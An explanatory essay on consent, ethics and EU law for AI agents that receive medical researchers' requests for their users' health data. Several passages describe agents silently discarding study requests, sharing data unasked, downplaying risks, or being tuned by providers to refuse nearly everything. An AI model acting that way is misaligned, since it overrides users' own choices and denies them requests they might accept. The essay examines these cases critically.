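# Consent and governance for AI agents that share their users' data with research

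## What an AI agent is asked when a study wants its user's data

An AI agent is software that acts for a person, its user, and can access the user's accounts and data and send that data to others. During 2026, the agents that ordinary people subscribe to gained access to medical records and to readings from watches and fitness bands. Medical researchers spend a lot of effort asking people for this sort of data. They normally ask the person on paper, in a clinic or through a website. An agent that reads its user's mail and can open the records could answer in the user's place, and it is not obvious how it should answer.

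Suppose university researchers working with a drug company ask an AI agent for three years of its user's heart-rate and sleep data, a medication list and phone-use logs. The data would be de-identified, meaning that names and other direct identifiers are removed or masked. The researchers want it for one described project and for future uses. The user has not seen the request, but she once told her agent, "I'm glad to help medical research, but not companies."

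The university is the requester here. In other cases the requester might be a company, a hospital, or software working for one of them.

### What agents can reach

An agent can already get most of the data this study needs, at least in the United States. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, current at the end of November 2026, lists what US users can connect: the patient portals of supported hospital systems, the clinic company One Medical, the testing company Function Health, and the two stores of health data on phones, Apple Health and Android's Health Connect. Data from wearables such as Oura and WHOOP comes through those phone stores, though some makers' own scores do not transfer. From conversations about health, ChatGPT can also save memories, which are notes about the user that it keeps for later chats.

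In January 2026 Anthropic announced similar links for paying US users of its assistant, Claude. Through one of them, *HealthEx*, Claude can fetch medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations, conditions and care plans. Anthropic says it cannot verify that such connectors will work as intended. *This new Google tool brings AI agents to your Fitbit* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's command-line tool gives AI assistants access to more than 40 health metrics, including heart rate and sleep.

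Some of these systems also work while the user is away. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a dot as a proactive assistant with its own computer. The dot uses the apps its user connects and starts with what ChatGPT already remembers. OpenAI extended dots to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, but still only US users can let a dot use Health.

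Phone-use logs differ from the other items in the request because none of the sources OpenAI lists for Health records which apps a person opened and when. Under the rules in Apple's *Health App & Privacy*, some types of Health data may also be unavailable to outside apps. The user would probably have to export the logs or give the agent access to a device. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that a dot could not see the files on his computer until he gave it access to the machine. In the example, the user exported her logs some months ago to ask whether late-night scrolling was making her lose sleep. Passing them to a study would be a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one she collected them for.

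How freely an agent uses its access depends on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, and take any supported action without asking. Sharing health information may need extra review. When Health launched in July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records to personalise a reply, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), but by late November the default was "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In July it excluded conversations that used connected health data from model training regardless of the user's settings, but by November those settings determined whether the conversations were used. A permission setting is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants, since someone who never opened the menu has expressed no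 view about research.

### Explaining, filtering and deciding

An agent could do three different jobs with a request, and the mildest is to explain it. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for biobanks, which store blood, tissue and the associated data for later research. In the proposed scheme, a tamper-resistant ledger records every planned and past use of a donated sample, and a language model answers the donor's questions about those uses. A human researcher still assesses whether the donor is willing to take part, and the donor can revoke or change her consent. The software does not consent on the donor's behalf, but it can still mislead her, and she will probably answer differently if the explanation opens with the drug company than if it opens with the disease.

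An agent that filters requests from studies chooses which ones its user sees. This is already technically possible. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run automatically when a new Gmail message arrives. Even though the agent sends nothing when it discards a request, it has refused without the user's knowledge, and against her wishes if she would have accepted.

An agent that decides for its user can make that mistake or a worse one, the unwanted share, in which it sends data the user would have refused to send. It can avoid both through deferral, which means letting the user decide.

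### One request from arrival to recall

The message comes by email in the university's name. Anyone can write such a message, so the agent has to establish who is really asking, including anyone backing the sender. The information sheet calls the drug company a "partner", which might mean that the company pays for the study, receives the data, or owns the results.

Next the agent has to work out what the request covers. The medication list may be wrong, since OpenAI warned at the launch of Health that a drug can stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. The logs and sleep data together describe someone's days and nights in far more detail than either does alone, which raises the risk of re-identification, where de-identified data is linked back to a person. If the study accepts partial answers, the agent could offer the sleep data and withhold the logs.

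Several parties check the request for different things. The university's ethics committee judges whether the study is acceptable to run. If the study has a data access committee, that committee decides which later applicants may use the collected data and on what terms. Neither committee knows this user. The agent's provider has its own safeguards. Before ChatGPT discloses Health information through another connected service, OpenAI checks that "the sharing matches your request", and its example is a training plan for a running partner. That check works when the user has asked for the information to be shared, but here the request comes from a stranger, and the transfer can be compared only with an old remark from the user. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action outright instead of prompting the user, so an unwanted refusal can come from the platform as well as from the agent's own reading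 of the request.

The user may also be asked to approve the sharing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts and argues that a nominal human "in the loop" is not enough. It argues that real oversight requires the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow, and that a supervisor may see only the final output when the events that mattered happened several steps earlier. This is expert judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits this case, because a user who taps "Allow" on a card about a file for a university has not seen how the agent put the file together.

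Much of her data left her phone long before this transfer. Dots run in the cloud, and OpenAI's own systems hold the data that users sync to Health, so the transfer to the study moves data from one organisation's servers to another's. If the agent removes the identifiers before sending the data, the university never receives her name with it. If the university removes them afterwards, "de-identified" describes only the data that the drug company and later users will get.

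Users can withdraw their data more easily from an AI company than from a study. When a user disconnects a source from Health, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Data that has already entered her conversations stays there until she deletes them, and OpenAI notes that saved files and memories must be deleted separately. Anthropic lets users ask it to delete their health data, or withdraw consent to its own use of the data, where the law provides for it. None of these controls affects the university's copy. Whether she can withdraw that copy depends on the study's terms, and no terms can remove her data from a published analysis.

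### Consent and its varieties

Informed consent is the usual ethical standard for research on people. Barnes and colleagues describe consent as valid when it is voluntary and based on an adequate understanding of the risks and benefits. But Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Consent*, point out that participants often do not understand the information sheet, particularly when it is long and technical. One project they describe, the Harvard Personal Genome Project, makes volunteers pass an online exam on the risks before they can agree to publish their genomes.

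Several models of consent have developed for biobanks, where nobody knows at the time of donation what the samples will be used for. They differ in how much a donor agrees to at once and how often the donor is asked again.

| Model | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Agrees to one described study | "Yes to this university's sleep project, and nothing else." |
| Broad consent | Agrees once to a range of future studies under stated oversight | "Yes to any later heart research that the ethics committee approves." |
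| Blanket consent | Agrees once to research of any kind | "Use it for whatever you like." |
| Tiered consent | Agrees separately for categories of data, use or recipient | "Sleep data yes, phone logs no." |
| Dynamic consent | Reviews and changes choices through a continuing online channel | Two years in, a participant logs on and closes her data to drug companies. |
| Meta consent | Chooses when and how researchers should ask in future | "Use my samples freely, but ask me whenever a company leads the study." |
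| Opt-out | Does nothing unless she objects | A health service passes records to researchers unless the patient registers a refusal. |

Dynamic consent is a channel, and it can carry the other models. As Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues explain, someone can give broad consent through such a platform and alter it later. The trouble with the more flexible models, according to Barnes and colleagues, is that they face the same kinds of objection as specific consent did: it is costly to keep informing people, and people get tired of choosing. This is where the appeal of an agent lies. Software can read the fortieth request as carefully as the first. (Whether its yes would have any legal validity is another matter.)

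The example request combines specific consent for the one project with consent for future uses. The consent for future uses is broad if the study sets limits and specifies who enforces them, and blanket if it does not. Somebody has to read the sheet to find out which.

### Why the user's instruction does not settle the answer

A standing instruction is a preference that the user states in advance for the agent to apply to later requests. A user's statement that "I'm glad to help medical research, but not companies" may not be one. She may have said it in passing, about something in the news, and the agent saved it as a memory. If she did mean it as a rule, the first half supports agreeing, because a university study is medical research, and the second half supports refusing, because a drug company is a company.

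A lot then depends on why she objects to companies, which is unclear from her sentence. If she dislikes their making money from patients' data, she would object to a partner that ends up with the patent, and de-identification changes nothing. If she fears what a company might learn about her, de-identification helps to the extent that it works, and she may not mind a partner that only funds the study and reads the published results. Or she may have been thinking of advertisers and insurers, without realizing that companies develop most of the drugs she takes.

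The rest of her instruction has gaps too. "Medical research" plausibly covers heart rate and medications, but she may never have imagined that it could include a record of her phone use. Being glad to help is also not the same as agreeing to share three years of data. Future uses might include studies that are not medical, or companies that have not yet joined, so if the agent agrees now, the sharing could be consistent with her instruction today but breach it in 2029.

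A more structured form would have helped. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues describe a tool, the Platform for Engaging Everyone Responsibly, in which participants mark in a matrix which types of access they approve. Their example of meta consent is closer to this user's case, with blanket consent for research on biological samples and specific consent for research that industry leads. She said "not companies", which is a refusal. If her remark were instead read as a request for specific consent, meaning "ask me when a company is involved", the agent should defer to her. The meta consent example also doesn't cover a study that a university leads with a company as a partner.

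The agent could send everything, decline, ask her, or offer the data for the one project on condition that the company never receives it. Each choice is defensible given what she said.

### Faithfulness and its yardsticks

Faithfulness is how closely an agent's decisions match those the user would make after understanding the request. Measuring it requires knowing what the user would have decided, and there are three possible standards for judging that.

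The easiest way to test whether an agent decides as its user would is to compare its answer with her first answer to the same request. This captures what people actually do, including deciding in haste. She may see the drug company's name and decline, or see the university's and accept, without reaching the clause on future uses. An agent that matches her perfectly on this measure has learned to reproduce her hasty decisions too.

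The decision she makes after reflection is closer to the definition, and to informed consent. To obtain it, someone explains the partner's role and the future uses of her data, answers her questions, and gives her a few days to think. This takes far more work, the person explaining may sway her, and reflection has no natural end.

The third possibility is a norm that most people accept, such as that data given for health research should not reach an employer. An agent that knows nothing about its user can still apply such a norm. But because the norm doesn't take the individual into account, it will misrepresent anyone who is unusually wary or generous about sharing data.

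In the example, these three standards could easily differ. The user says no when she first sees that a drug company is involved. After learning that the company will see only summary results, she says yes to the project and no to the future uses. A common norm might allow everything requested, under proper oversight. An agent that declined everything would then match her first answer but not her second answer or the norm. A figure for how accurately an agent predicts its user therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the predictions with.

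A single agreement figure also combines two kinds of error, unwanted shares and unwanted refusals. Suppose the user would accept 80 requests out of 100. An agent that accepts all of them agrees with her 80 times and makes 20 unwanted shares. An agent that declines all of them agrees with her only 20 times and makes 80 unwanted refusals, but no unwanted shares. The first agent scores four times as high, even though a study can often ask again after a refusal and the user may never get shared data back. An agent that defers to her every time makes neither error, but she has to read all 100 requests herself.

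## Ethical arguments about letting software give consent

Philosophers and lawyers who write about privacy have argued that people cannot keep up with requests for their data, and that software should answer some of these requests for them. Most are writing about website terms and cookie banners, so their arguments need adjusting when a medical study makes the request.

### The case for automated consent

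Andreotta and Lundgren (2024), in *Automated Informed Consent*, discuss software that learns a person's privacy preferences and then does the consenting for her. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. People receive more requests for their data than they can read and understand.
2. A yes from someone who hasn't read the request is weak evidence of what she wants, so acting on it does little to respect her.
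3. Software can read every request and compare it with values she has stated.
4. So letting the software answer may respect her better than collecting her unread yes.

Premise 1 is well supported on the web. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite an estimate that reading privacy policies would take the average person forty minutes a day. They also cite a study suggesting that only 0.2 percent of software buyers open the licence agreement for even one second. Kahana (2026), in *The Privacy Veil*, gives a figure of thirty working days a year for reading privacy policies, which is about the same as the first estimate.

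Research requests are much rarer, and someone who gets one a year can read it. The premise that people get too many requests to read holds better for biobanks, which may use stored samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, according to *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019). It may also become true for everyone once studies can write to agents, because asking will then take almost no effort.

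The conclusion is only comparative. Consent given by software may be better than clicking "agree" without reading, but still worse than consent given after a conversation with a research nurse. It may also be worse than asking people less often, which is what defenders of broad consent want.

Andreotta and Lundgren distinguish three versions of automated consent: one that rejects everything, a semi-automated one, and a fully automated one that may use machine learning. In an episode of The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, the privacy researchers Simone Fischer-Hübner and Victor Morel argue that people should fully automate only refusals and withdrawals. That seems right for advertisers, since nobody else loses much when a person refuses them, but future patients may lose something when software automatically refuses a study.

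Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg are more reserved about automation. Cameron (2018) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* that they accept that software on either side, whether it notifies people or chooses for them, may improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices. But they want a partnership in which the parties keep renewing consent. By that standard, an agent that silently answered every request would fall short even if all its answers were right, because the user and the researchers would never deal with each other.

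### Whether the user must understand the request herself

Valid consent requires the user to understand the study, and a user does not understand it if only the agent has read the information sheet.

*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) offers a reply, though it defends broad consent, not agents. People often delegate choices, as when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant. They need to know how the friend will choose, what values will count and what the choice is meant to achieve, but not what is on the menu. By the same reasoning, a user must understand how an agent decides, but can leave the details of the sleep study to it.

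The reply works, but it requires users to understand how their agent makes decisions. Few could say how it would weigh "medical research" against "not companies", and its maker might struggle too. The restaurant comparison also makes delegation look easier than it is, because the effects of sharing data can last much longer than those of a bad dinner.

A person's own choice may not always be the better guide. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent: a royal road to research consent?*, imagine a donor called Melvin who gives his genetic data to one study and refuses another. He may have refused on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or reacted unconsciously to a woman's name at the head of the project. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that respecting autonomy means respecting reflective self-government, which a mere choice may not show. This helps the case for agents,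 because software working from values that Melvin has thought about would at least avoid slips such as pressing the wrong button.

Melvin's agent could, however, apply his prejudice reliably. If he told it to refuse all studies led by women, Bruns and Winkler would say that nobody has a moral obligation to limit the use of his data in that way. That seems right for a biobank, which can decline to offer him such a choice. An agent differs because overriding him would mean sending his data against his will.

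Andreotta and Lundgren also ask whether automated consent would erode people's online competence. This worry matters more if automated consent is defended as a form of delegation, because a user who never reads a request gradually loses the ability to tell whether her agent answers well. The agent could occasionally pass her a request it could have answered alone, which would keep her in practice and let her check it.

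### Uses that nobody foresaw

Froomkin (2018), in *Big Data*, argues that for consent to be informed, the person requesting it must at least know what she is asking for. Big data analysis fails this requirement because one of its purposes is to find patterns that nobody expected. A user who gives instructions in advance has a similar problem, since she can't decide about uses she hasn't imagined.

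Mikkelsen and colleagues give the example of a donor who agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique for studying one type of cancer. The biobank releases her samples because its records show only the category she chose, not her reasons.

An agent might do better because it can store her reasons along with her answer, read each new request when it arrives, and ask her if anything has changed. But it can't store an assumption she never voiced, and this donor had no reason to mention cloning. A cautious agent would therefore defer whenever a method or recipient is new, even if the category matches.

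All this applies only to requests that come back to the agent. Once a university holds three years of heart-rate data with consent for future uses, the agent may hear nothing about those uses. Withdrawal is also limited. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, another agent may act as if the consent still held, and recipients may already have stored the data. An agent that can reconsider therefore has a reason to prefer agreeing to one project at a time. Researchers would then have to ask again for each project, which broad consent was meant to avoid.

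### Whose interests the agent serves

Pasquale and Carter expect that firms seeking data will build their own privacy agents and promote them jointly. App stores run by companies with similar interests could rank stricter agents lower. A disloyal agent could play down the risks when explaining a request, or collect data on the pretext of needing it for the explanation.

In health research, the agent's maker might sell services to the drug company or want the data itself, which could bias the agent toward consent. A provider afraid of lawsuits might instead tune its agent to refuse nearly everything, and users would have little chance of noticing the studies they had missed.

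Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license agents after checking them for bias, fund public ones, or treat agents as fiduciaries, with a legal duty to put the user's interests first. They also mention a European Law Institute proposal that agents disclose conflicts of interest before anyone signs up, but note that people don't read disclosures. Kahana likewise proposes a legally recognised agent with fiduciary duties.

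A fiduciary duty is the more promising remedy, but loyalty would have to be defined differently here than in finance. A loyal financial adviser tries to make her client richer. Studies often offer participants little or nothing, so an agent that considered only its user's own benefit would refuse almost all of them. The agent would have to be loyal to the user's values, including the user's wish to help strangers, and a breach of that duty is much harder to prove than a bad investment.

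### Private choices and public rules

Even if every agent were loyal, Pasquale and Carter would call agents a second-best response. They think strong regulation of data collection may well be the best one, and they turn to agents largely because US federal politics makes such regulation unlikely.

Pasquale and Carter worry that choices which make sense individually can have bad results collectively. For example, a customer might let her banking app track her activity on other apps in exchange for a small discount. If enough customers do the same, the bank gains a view of their lives worth far more than it paid. They suggest that governments might require firms to pay people at least 66 percent of the expected value of their data, or an equivalent royalty. An agent that follows one user's preferences does not address this problem, and might make it worse by agreeing faster.

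Medical research already has more public oversight than banking apps do, and the more likely loss there is a gradual weakening of committee review. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, object that asking participants about each project individualises ethical review. Agents would shift much of that review to software. A user's agent may be able to tell whether a study suits her, but it is badly placed to judge whether the science is sound or the safeguards are adequate. A committee should judge those first, and the agent should choose only among the studies it approves. Agents and public rules can coexist under this arrangement, and Pasquale and Carter themselves remain "cautiously optimistic" about trying agents.

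### Proxy, instruction and prediction

A human proxy gets her authority from an appointment or, when the person she represents has lost the capacity to decide, from the law and often from her relationship with that person. Mikkelsen and colleagues mention such surrogates for biobank participants. A proxy can judge a case nobody anticipated, and others can question her about it afterwards. Within limits, her decision stands even if the person she represents would have decided differently.

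A standing instruction gets its authority from the user's own earlier act and covers only what she meant by it. Pasquale and Carter compare a short interview about privacy preferences to Five Wishes, a form on which patients record what they want at the end of life. But they then have the agent extrapolate from the interview to proposals the user has never seen, which means the agent is predicting her wishes rather than following an instruction.

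An agent that correctly predicts its user would consent still doesn't have her consent. Similarly, someone who takes her neighbour's ladder without asking lacks his permission, even if she is certain he would have lent it. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "consent inference problem" for the equivalent question about robots, which is whether a user has implicitly consented when a robot infers her goals and acts unasked. If her data leaves her control, she surely has not, however accurate the inference. A user can tell her agent "if you're sure I'd agree, go ahead", but then the permission comes from her instruction, and the prediction only determines when it applies.

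The user with the sleep data has not said anything like that. Her remark about companies justifies the agent in explaining the request to her or holding it until she has seen it, but not in sending anything.

Expressly appointing the agent would help, but the agent would still differ from a human proxy, who can be held accountable for betraying someone's trust. Who should be held accountable for an agent is one of the questions Andreotta and Lundgren want settled before automated consent spreads.

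### Four criteria applied to an agent

Mikkelsen and colleagues judge consent models for biobanks by three criteria, and Barnes and colleagues add a fourth.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | People learn the relevant risks and benefits before they choose. |
| Value | People can assess whether the research fits their values and decide accordingly. |
| Duration | Protection lasts as long as participation does, with a real chance to reconsider and withdraw. |
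| Balance | The model weighs individual autonomy against society's interest in medical progress, and honours justice. |

Consent must be informed, but an agent may focus on less useful information. The main risk in a biobank is that personal data leaks or reaches the wrong people, and Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that this risk depends much more on how the biobank is run than on any one study. An agent may therefore learn more that matters from the biobank's security and access policies than from forty study protocols. The agent could also leak data itself. The requirement concerns what the person knows, so an agent that informs itself but never tells her does not meet it, unless it is enough for her to understand what she has delegated.

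The value criterion suits agents best, because they can compare each project with the user's reasons as well as with categories. The case for agents is more mixed on duration. Biobank participants often hear nothing for years and may forget that they are taking part. An agent could remind them, but a user may also forget what she authorised her agent to do, or change her mind without telling it. If she switches providers, the new agent may have no record of her earlier agreements.

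The balance of a study's sample depends heavily on the agents' default settings. If the agents on millions of phones tend to refuse by default, studies lose participants, and those who remain may be unrepresentative. Barnes and colleagues favour letting donors authorise access in advance by criteria they set themselves, which they call "prosenting". This would let willing people agree without answering each request.

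The criteria don't settle which model is best. *From consent to participatory governance*, an interview study about stem cell research, used all four to sort its participants' views. Two interviewees favoured specific consent, three broad consent and one dynamic consent.

### The dispute over broad and dynamic consent

Critics of broad consent say nobody can give informed agreement to studies that don't exist yet. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that the main risks are known at enrolment, because they come from the biobank, and that a single consent leaves time and money for a proper face-to-face conversation. They concede that plain broad consent fails on value and duration. Their "deep" version adds a review of whether each new study falls within what participants agreed to. It also adds regular reports to participants, perhaps yearly, and the consent lapses if the reports stop.

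Dynamic consent is meant to give people more control when researchers use it to ask about every study, but critics think it places too great a burden on them. Barnes and colleagues point to the fatigue of repeated requests and to research on choice overload, in which too many options leave people less able to decide and less satisfied. Steinsbekk and colleagues add that dynamic consent may encourage the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a study exists to treat the people in it. Bruns and Winkler, drawing on the same paper, doubt that the extra choices have much value, since many would be between studies that differ only in minor details. Mikkelsen and colleagues note that a donor who answers at home may have a relative watching her.

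Defenders of dynamic consent can say that participants choose how involved to be, and that the platform can offer broad consent too. Bruns and Winkler answer that dynamic consent is then a useful technology but no longer an alternative to broad consent. They add that if broad consent were too uninformed to be valid, researchers couldn't accept it even from people who want to give it, and those people would have to answer every consent request in the name of their own autonomy.

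Sheehan and colleagues question why participants should control the terms of their involvement. They argue that research relies on expertise and stable participation, and that future patients suffer if people keep changing the terms. They compare research to a flight rather than a sandwich shop. Customers in a sandwich shop rightly choose their own fillings, whereas airline passengers choose whether to fly but can't change the destination once the plane is taxiing.

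If agents read the requests, fatigue is no longer a decisive objection to asking about each study, but the objections about trivial choices, individualised review and authority remain as strong as before.

The airline comparison fits samples already stored in a freezer under agreed terms better than it fits data a user has yet to share. A user whose phone will hold next month's sleep data is like someone who has not yet boarded, and the researchers' authority over their study does not give them authority over whether her phone sends that data.

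Deep broad consent would allow an agent to play a smaller role. The agent could read the biobank's yearly report, compare it with what the user cares about, and tell her if she might want to withdraw. She would still make that decision, and the researchers would still design the study.

### The case for meta consent

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who proposed meta consent, start from the fact that people differ in how often they want to be asked. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* gives four reasons for keeping consent when researchers reuse health records: it lets people approve or reject a project's purpose, protect themselves from harm, control private information, and keep their trust in health professionals. The paper also accepts that asking about every project could impede valuable research. Meta consent lets each person decide how to balance these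 concerns. As Sheehan and colleagues describe the proposal, people would first choose when they reach adulthood and get reminders every few years.

Meta consent suits an agent well because the user's preference is a rule about when to ask her, so an agent that follows it does not need to know what she would say.

The weak point of a user's instructions to her agent is the categories they rely on. Mikkelsen and colleagues observe that much, perhaps most, medical research in public institutions now involves private partners, in arrangements that range from occasional advice to shared patents. A user who says "ask me whenever a company is involved" may therefore get nearly as many questions as before. If she says "not companies" and the agent takes her literally, it may refuse most of the research she meant to help. Unlike a form with two boxes, an agent can ask what kind of involvement bothers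 her, but someone still has to decide which arrangements count.

Others object that meta consent doesn't solve the original problem. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports the philosopher Neil Manson's criticism that future uses stay unknowable however people choose to consent. Bruns and Winkler add that if meta consent is meant to fix the defects of broad consent, it can't offer broad consent as an option. Both points are problems for anyone who thinks broad consent is invalid, but they do little to weaken the simpler claim that broad consent is acceptable and that some people would still like to be asked more often.

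### What the user owes to patients, relatives and groups

Some ethicists hold that people have a duty to contribute to research, which would make refusal more than the user's own business. They reason that people ought to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little burden to themselves. Sharing de-identified sleep data seems to be a way to help with little burden, provided that the de-identification works. Sheehan and colleagues describe a moral imperative to conduct research and count leaving data unused as a harm. Bruns and Winkler do not go as far as claiming a duty. They compare health data with organ donation and argue that society can reasonably expect people who object to say so, which supports an opt-out system.

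Even if people have a duty to share their data with research, that wouldn't entitle their agents to share it unasked. A person may have a duty to give to charity, but her bank may not donate her money without her permission. Legislators who adopt an opt-out do it in public and can be voted out, whereas a company that sets its agents to share by default isn't accountable in the same way. Such a duty would support an agent that suggests worthwhile studies to its user and takes the downsides of refusing into account.

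Relatives also have a claim to consideration when an agent shares a user's health data. Her genetic data contains information about her parents, siblings and children, and her medication list may indicate a hereditary condition that her brother shares. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) considers an agent that posts a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends. It argues that the agent has obligations to the friends too, and that ideally anyone the action may harm must consent. This is workable for a photograph, but for a genome it would give every cousin a veto, and asking the cousins could itself reveal the user's diagnosis. It would be more practical for the agent to tell its user when data also describes her family and let her decide.

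Individual consent protects a person better than it protects a group. *Informed consent and registry-based research*, which concerns a Danish registry of circumcisions, argues that research on religious circumcision may stigmatise those who practise it, put social pressure on them and produce biased results. It concludes that researchers should obtain consent, and argues that email and smartphone apps make this feasible. But one member's refusal barely protects the group, because a study of the other members can reach the same finding. If many refuse, the group gains some protection, but the study may lose its validity. Agents could make it easy to organise a collective refusal. They could also cause one by accident, if a provider's default setting led thousands of members to refuse a study that most of them would have wanted.

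## What the law accepts as permission from an agent

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law written for AI agents that answer requests from medical studies. Lawyers have to rely on general consent rules, which legislators wrote with people in mind, and a few narrower rules that let software or a representative act for someone. Most of the narrower rules cover refusals, so an agent's refusal has a clearer legal basis than its consent.

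### Consent under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (a controller) needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is one such basis, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Consent is freely given if the user can refuse without losing out. A provider that offered its health features only to people who let their agents share data with studies would probably fail this test. The GDPR also requires consent to be specific, which means it must be given for stated purposes, and "I'm glad to help medical research" is probably too vague. For consent to be informed, the user herself must know at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for.

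Consent is unambiguous when the person makes a statement or takes a clear affirmative action. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, choosing technical settings can be enough, but silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not. Turning on a setting that shares sleep data with university studies could therefore count as an affirmative action, but not if the agent came with the setting already on and the user simply left it that way.

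The GDPR is stricter about health data. It prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, and the consent exception requires explicit consent. Regulators take this to mean an express statement, so an agent's prediction that its user would agree does not qualify.

It is less clear whether the user could appoint the agent to decide for her. The GDPR lets parents consent to online services for young children, but has no rule on whether a capable adult may have someone else consent for her. A related law, the Data Governance Act of 2022, doesn't settle the question either. The Commission's draft stated that people could not delegate their GDPR rights to a data cooperative, but the final version states only that the rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. Delegating a right is different from waiving it, so there is arguably room for an appointed representative, though the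 user would still have to be informed. The problem doesn't arise if the agent only delivers a yes she has already given to this study.

The study may also need her consent for two different things. Doan, Florea and Carter (2023), in *Legal-Ethical Challenges and Technological Solutions to e-Health Data Consent in the EU*, distinguish consent to take part in research from consent to the processing of personal data. Researchers may ask for consent to take part but rely on another legal basis to process the data. The GDPR's right to withdraw consent then doesn't apply to the data, and Doan and colleagues warn that participants may wrongly believe they are in control. An agent should find out which basis the study relies on before telling its user that she can always withdraw later.

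### Research without consent to each study

The GDPR is ambiguous about broad consent. One recital allows consent to "certain areas of scientific research", but Doan and colleagues point out that the articles contain no such allowance. Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues consider blanket permission for "future research" hard to reconcile with the GDPR (*Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*).

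The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, is more accommodating. In draft guidelines, it accepts that explicit consent for health data can be broad or dynamic (EDPB, 2026). It expects researchers who use broad consent to add safeguards that make up for the vague purpose. Researchers can also combine broad and dynamic consent. The board adopted the draft on 15 April 2026 and invited comments until 25 June, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026).

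Drug companies benefit from these rules too. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* notes that the draft treats their clinical trials as scientific research if the trials meet the board's criteria. A user who says "medical research, but not companies" is therefore making a distinction that the GDPR does not make.

EU or national law can also permit research on health data without consent, subject to safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Phuyal and colleagues report that in many member states large collections of health data rely on these legal grounds more often than on consent. National rules vary, so consent that is valid in one country may be inadequate in another.

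People can object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to research that goes ahead without their consent, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The GDPR expressly lets people object by automated means when they use online services, but it has no equivalent provision for giving consent.

### The opt-out in the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will take many decisions about health records away from users and their agents, because nobody will have to ask patients before supplying their data for research. This EU regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Researchers will ask a public health data access body for a permit, then analyse the data in a secure computing environment, where they may not try to re-identify anyone. Hospitals and other data holders will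 have to supply the data, which can include data from wellness apps.

The user in the example will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice. Opting out keeps her data out of new permits but doesn't stop research under earlier ones, and member states may override it for some public-interest purposes. The regulation doesn't require countries to offer an opt-out that covers only companies' research. Unless her country offers one, she would have to refuse both company and university research or accept both.

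An agent could remind a patient that the opt-out exists. It is less certain whether the agent could opt out for her. The EHDS requires countries to let patients authorise someone else to access their records, but that person must be human.

Phuyal and colleagues expect consent to remain more important where people contribute data themselves, for example from patient-held records or personal health apps. A user whose agent shares data in reply to a study's request is contributing it in this way.

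### The Digital Omnibus and machine-readable choices

The EU has considered giving software a larger part in consent. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. A proposed Article 88b would have required websites and apps to accept a machine-readable yes or no. The user would make her choice in software such as a browser or a digital identity wallet, which would send it automatically. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026), controllers would have had 24 months to comply and the larger browser makers 48.

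People can use such signals to give consent as well as to refuse it. One example in *Privacy signals* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group EDRi, is consent to one specific use of data. The campaign group MyData Global (2026) expects that some people may use agentic AI to manage these signals.

The dispute over Article 88b was mainly about advertising. A study produced for Google estimated that browser-level consent would cost European businesses €40–50 billion a year in advertising revenue, and PPC Land reports that Germany, France and Poland had pushed for the article's removal. Member-state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position removes Article 88b, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament could still try to restore it. In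 *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its own position in February, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final law.

Even if Parliament succeeded, a signal would only convey the user's decision. It would not inform her about the study, and the GDPR's conditions for valid consent would still apply. Article 88b also concerned websites and other online interfaces, so it might not cover a request sent by email.

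Another part of the package comes closer to what an agent does. The proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, would let companies that connect people with those who want to use their data register as recognised intermediaries. Intermediaries would have to act in people's best interest and, where appropriate, advise them about intended uses before they consent. They could not use the data for their own purposes, so an AI company that trained its models on the same health data would struggle to qualify. Intermediaries would only inform and advise, and the person would still give the consent.

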